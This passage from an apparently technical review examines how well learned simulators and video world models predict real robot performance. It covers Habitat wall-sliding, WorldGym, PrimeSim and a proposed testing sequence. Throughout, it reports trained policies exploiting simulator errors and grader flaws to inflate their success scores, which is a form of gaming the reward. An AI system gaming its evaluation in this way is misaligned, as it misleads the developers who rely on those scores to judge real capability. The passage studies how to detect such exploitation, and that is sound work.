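In the Habitat simulator, an agent that hit a wall slid along it. Agents learned to take shortcuts this way, and because the software measured each step as a straight line, some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible path. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while success in the real world varied widely. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

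Turning sliding off raised the correlation to 0.84. On a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88, and the number of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because Kadian and colleagues tried sliding on and off with eleven levels of movement noise and kept the combination that gave the highest correlation for the same nine agents. Even ignoring that choice, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 correlation is wide, from about 0.41 to 0.97, because it is based on only nine agents.

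Their data also allow an artifact-removal test. The tester removes one suspected flaw from the simulator, rescores the same policies without retraining, and checks whether scores drop more for policies trained with the flaw than for those trained without it. The table shows the policies' average route-weighted scores.

| Agents | Sliding on | Sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
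| Six trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Agents trained with sliding scored 0.20 lower when it was turned off. Agents trained without sliding also scored 0.13 lower when it was off, so sliding helps even agents that bump into things without having learned to exploit it. Only the remaining 0.07 suggests learned exploitation, and even that is uncertain because the two groups also trained with different amounts of movement noise. The agents trained with sliding did slightly better on the real robot, so an exploit can inflate a policy's score without making the policy useless.

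Artifact removal finds only flaws that someone already suspects. It also needs a simulator with a setting to change, which a video model lacks.

#### Across policies or across tasks

Later comparisons confirm that simulated results are a much better guide to real ones when the simulator closely matches the test conditions. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared simulated and real results for controllers built on different vision networks. The correlation between the two was −0.475 for a general set of simulated benchmarks and 0.895 for simulations that closely copied the real set-up.

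A high correlation between simulated and real scores also doesn't necessarily show that a simulator can distinguish good policies from bad ones, which is what a policy designer needs. *X2Real* reports a correlation of 0.84 for a single policy on several tasks. This shows only that the simulator can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* provides stronger evidence. It tested eight policies in a video model over 4,188 rollouts and found a rank correlation of 0.970 with a real-world leaderboard.

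### WorldGym and unfamiliar actions

The first version of WorldGym, by Quevedo and colleagues, is a video model used in place of the real robot to evaluate policies. GPT-4o classifies each attempt as a success or failure from a sample of the generated frames. To measure the true success rates, Quevedo and colleagues ran the same kinds of attempts in LIBERO. They also degraded the policy by adding random noise to its actions.

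| Policy | True success | Success estimated in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, average of four task groups | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the video model preserves the ranking of policies. It does rank the three noisy policies correctly, but chance alone would put three policies in the right order one time in six. The paper reports the original policy separately, and the model's estimates place it below the least noisy policy, although its true success rate is about seven times as high. The estimates are imprecise enough that this reversal could be due to chance, but the overestimate for the noisy policy is harder to explain that way.

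The grader, GPT-4o, probably isn't the main cause of the false successes, since it seldom marked a failure as a success on recordings with known outcomes. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the video model tends to generate false successes when the actions are unlike those in its training data. Reinforcement learning also produces unfamiliar actions, and it selects those that appear to succeed.

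The published version, *WorldGym*, reports that success in the video model correlates highly with success on real robots. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which reuses the test, describes three policies on 17 tasks. The grader receives only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each attempt, so it would miss a cup that vanished at frame 25 and reappeared at frame 35. The paper also calculates correlations over all 51 combinations of policy and task, which mixes differences between policies with differences between tasks.

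Sharma and colleagues also trained a policy inside WorldGym, then tested it on a real arm. Success at putting an eggplant into a sink rose from 4% to 72%, and into a basket from 8% to 78%. Opening a drawer improved from 40% to 58%, while closing one stayed at 62%. These gains show that the policy learned real skills. But the researchers used WorldGym again to compare versions trained with extra objects, instructions or tasks, which scored 78 to 81%, with the basic version, which scored 74%. All the versions had trained in WorldGym, so the higher scores could come from better exploitation of its errors.

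### PrimeSim before and after training

In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a simulator of the same name both on fixed policies and on a policy that trained inside it. The simulator is a video model trained on about 30,000 hours of robot demonstrations. They ran eight policies, whose success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29% to 85%, from the same 300 starting states in LIBERO and in PrimeSim. PrimeSim ranked all eight correctly, and its estimates of their success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7 at most. A simpler video model ranked some of them in the wrong order and underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18 points.

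A simulator that ranks fixed policies perfectly can still misrank a policy that exploits its errors. Suppose it ranks eight policies correctly, but a ninth exploits an error and ranks first in the simulator and last in reality. A team that picked the top policy in the simulator would then pick the worst one. Each of the original eight is off by one rank and the ninth by eight, so Σd² is 72 and the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.4.

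Davies and colleagues also trained a policy inside PrimeSim, for 200 steps. The policy's success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's estimate of that rate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. The estimate was slightly too low before and after training, so there is no sign that the policy learned to exploit the simulator.

This is encouraging, but it comes from one short training run. The trained policy also ended within the range of the eight fixed policies, where the simulator was already known to be accurate. Even with 300 independent attempts in each place, the margin of error on the difference between the two final rates would be about 7 points, enough to hide a modest exploit. WoVR's curves diverged in a similar setup, with LIBERO as the true environment and a video model built from the same base. Simulators can therefore stay reliable during some optimisation, but nobody has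 established how much. Davies and colleagues did not test longer training, and they ran all their policy tests in simulation.

The grader is worth checking in longer runs. In PrimeSim, an attempt counts as a success if a classifier accepts any one of its frames. If the classifier wrongly accepted one frame in a thousand, and its errors were independent, 18% of failed 200-frame attempts would earn a reward. Training could raise that share if the agent learned arm positions that the classifier wrongly accepts.

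*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) standardizes the before-and-after comparison. The tester fits the learned simulator and the grader to data from a physics simulator, freezes both, trains a policy against them, and scores the policy in the physics simulator. This directly measures how useful a learned simulator is for training, but it requires a full training run for each one tested.

### A second simulator or a trusted policy

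When real trials are unavailable, a team can test the policy in another learned simulator. If its success rate rises from 50% to 90% in the training simulator but only to 55% in the other, the policy may have learned something specific to the training simulator. The second simulator may also be harder, and running a control policy trained in neither helps check for this.

The closest thing to a validation of this test is the *LOGIGEN* experiment, where a new simulated customer revealed that an agent depended on the old one. The test has no comparable support for robots. It also fails if both simulators share the error, as in the examples that Bastani and colleagues constructed. PrimeSim, the WoVR simulator and the simpler model that Davies and colleagues compared with PrimeSim all start from the same video generator, Wan2.2, so they may well share some errors. A useful second simulator would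 differ from the first in its starting weights, its recordings and its grader.

A team with a policy that already works on the real robot can reverse the test by running that policy in the simulator, as in the walk test for the four-legged robot. If the policy fails there, that is good evidence of a simulator error, but its success is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate, because a competent policy may never go near the fault. For example, a robot that always drives around the table behaves normally even in a simulator where the table isn't solid.

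### Tests that need no ground truth

The remaining tests need neither real outcomes nor a trusted policy, so they are practical to run throughout training. They can identify suspect predictions, but they cannot show that a skill is real.

A little algebra makes clear what ensemble disagreement misses. Write network i's prediction of a step as

mᵢ = truth + b + eᵢ,

where b is an error that all the networks share and eᵢ is the network's own. Disagreement measures only the spread of the eᵢ, because b is the same for every network and cancels out. If every recording of a closing gripper ends with a lifted object, all five networks will predict a lift and disagreement will be close to zero. In the audit of the walking robot, disagreement ranked predictions by their error well but greatly understated the size of the errors.

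Distance from the training data measures how far a policy's states and actions lie from the nearest recorded ones. In the same audit, policies that failed had moved much further from the recordings than one that walked most of the time. But a large distance may also mean that the policy has found a good new route. A small distance doesn't rule out a spurious skill, because some errors lie within the data, like the objects that moved by themselves because human operators had nudged them during recording. It also helps to measure real states where possible, since imagined ones can seem misleadingly close to the recorded ones.

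Physical consistency tests use facts that hold whatever the policy does, such as that an object stays put if nothing touches it. The tester moves the simulated arm through empty space and counts any object that moves as an error. On the no-contact tests of this kind in WorldSimProbe, a benchmark that Davies and colleagues used, PrimeSim scored 85.7 and five other simulators scored between 58 and 78. On reproducing contacts such as pushes, pulls and drops, PrimeSim scored only 37.1, and no other simulator exceeded 25.

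The benchmark also tests for a subtler fault, in which the simulated arm doesn't follow its command but the objects respond as if it had. A video with that fault can look natural. It is unclear what these scores imply for policies. PrimeSim had the best average score and also ranked policies very accurately, but one example is not enough to establish a connection. Davies and colleagues themselves say that a high score does not indicate downstream usefulness. Consistency tests also miss errors that are physically possible, such as a drawer that opens more easily than the real one.

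### Why a reused test loses value

Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a policy during training, tests each in 30 real trials, and keeps the one with the highest score. If every version has a true success rate of 80%, the highest score will average about 92%. This is the selection bias described earlier, and it affects real trials as much as simulated ones. Thirty new trials of the chosen version would average 80%.

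Using a test as a reward does more damage than using it for selection, because training creates new policies to suit the test, while selection can only choose among existing ones. For example, a policy penalised for ensemble disagreement learns to avoid states where the networks differ, and may end up in states where they share an error. Low disagreement is then a product of training and no longer provides a separate check.

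Tests of simulators can also overstate performance when they are used to choose a design. Ma and colleagues used their benchmark to find which designs agree best with real outcomes, built GigaWorld-1 based on the results, and report a 14.9% gain over strong competitors on the same benchmark's main measure. Some of that gain may be specific to the benchmark's eight task families, and testing on new tasks and policies would show how much.

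### A testing sequence for a small team

The checks below start with the easiest to run and reserve real trials for decisions that depend on them. No experiment has validated this proposed sequence as a whole, and the evidence for its steps varies.

1. Set aside some starting positions and a budget of real trials for the final test. Nobody uses them for training or for choosing between policies. Ordinary statistics justifies this step.
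2. Have people check the grader on both real and generated videos, including failures that look like successes. Several studies support this, mostly with small samples.
3. Replay recorded actions in the simulator, and add a few commands that should touch nothing. This finds simulator errors, but **no validated threshold** separates a simulator that is safe to train in from one that isn't.
4. Run every policy with known real results in the simulator, including deliberately bad ones, and compare both the ranking and the success rates. The evidence is good for fixed policies and thin for policies trained in the simulator.
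5. During training, record ensemble disagreement and distance from the data, and keep at least one of them out of the reward. Both can indicate prediction error, but their use as **alarms for spurious skills lacks validation**.
6. At two or three points in training, run about 30 matched attempts in the simulator and on the robot. This is the best-supported step. It will usually reveal a gap of 30 points and often miss one of 10.
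7. If a gap appears, replay the policy's simulated actions on the robot and have a person grade the result. Then test the policy under the exact training conditions, and remove any suspected artifact. A second learned simulator may help if more robot time is impossible, but for robots that step is **not validated**.
8. Choose one policy, run it once on the trials set aside at the start, and report the number of trials with the result. If the team goes back to training after seeing the score, the next final test needs new trials.
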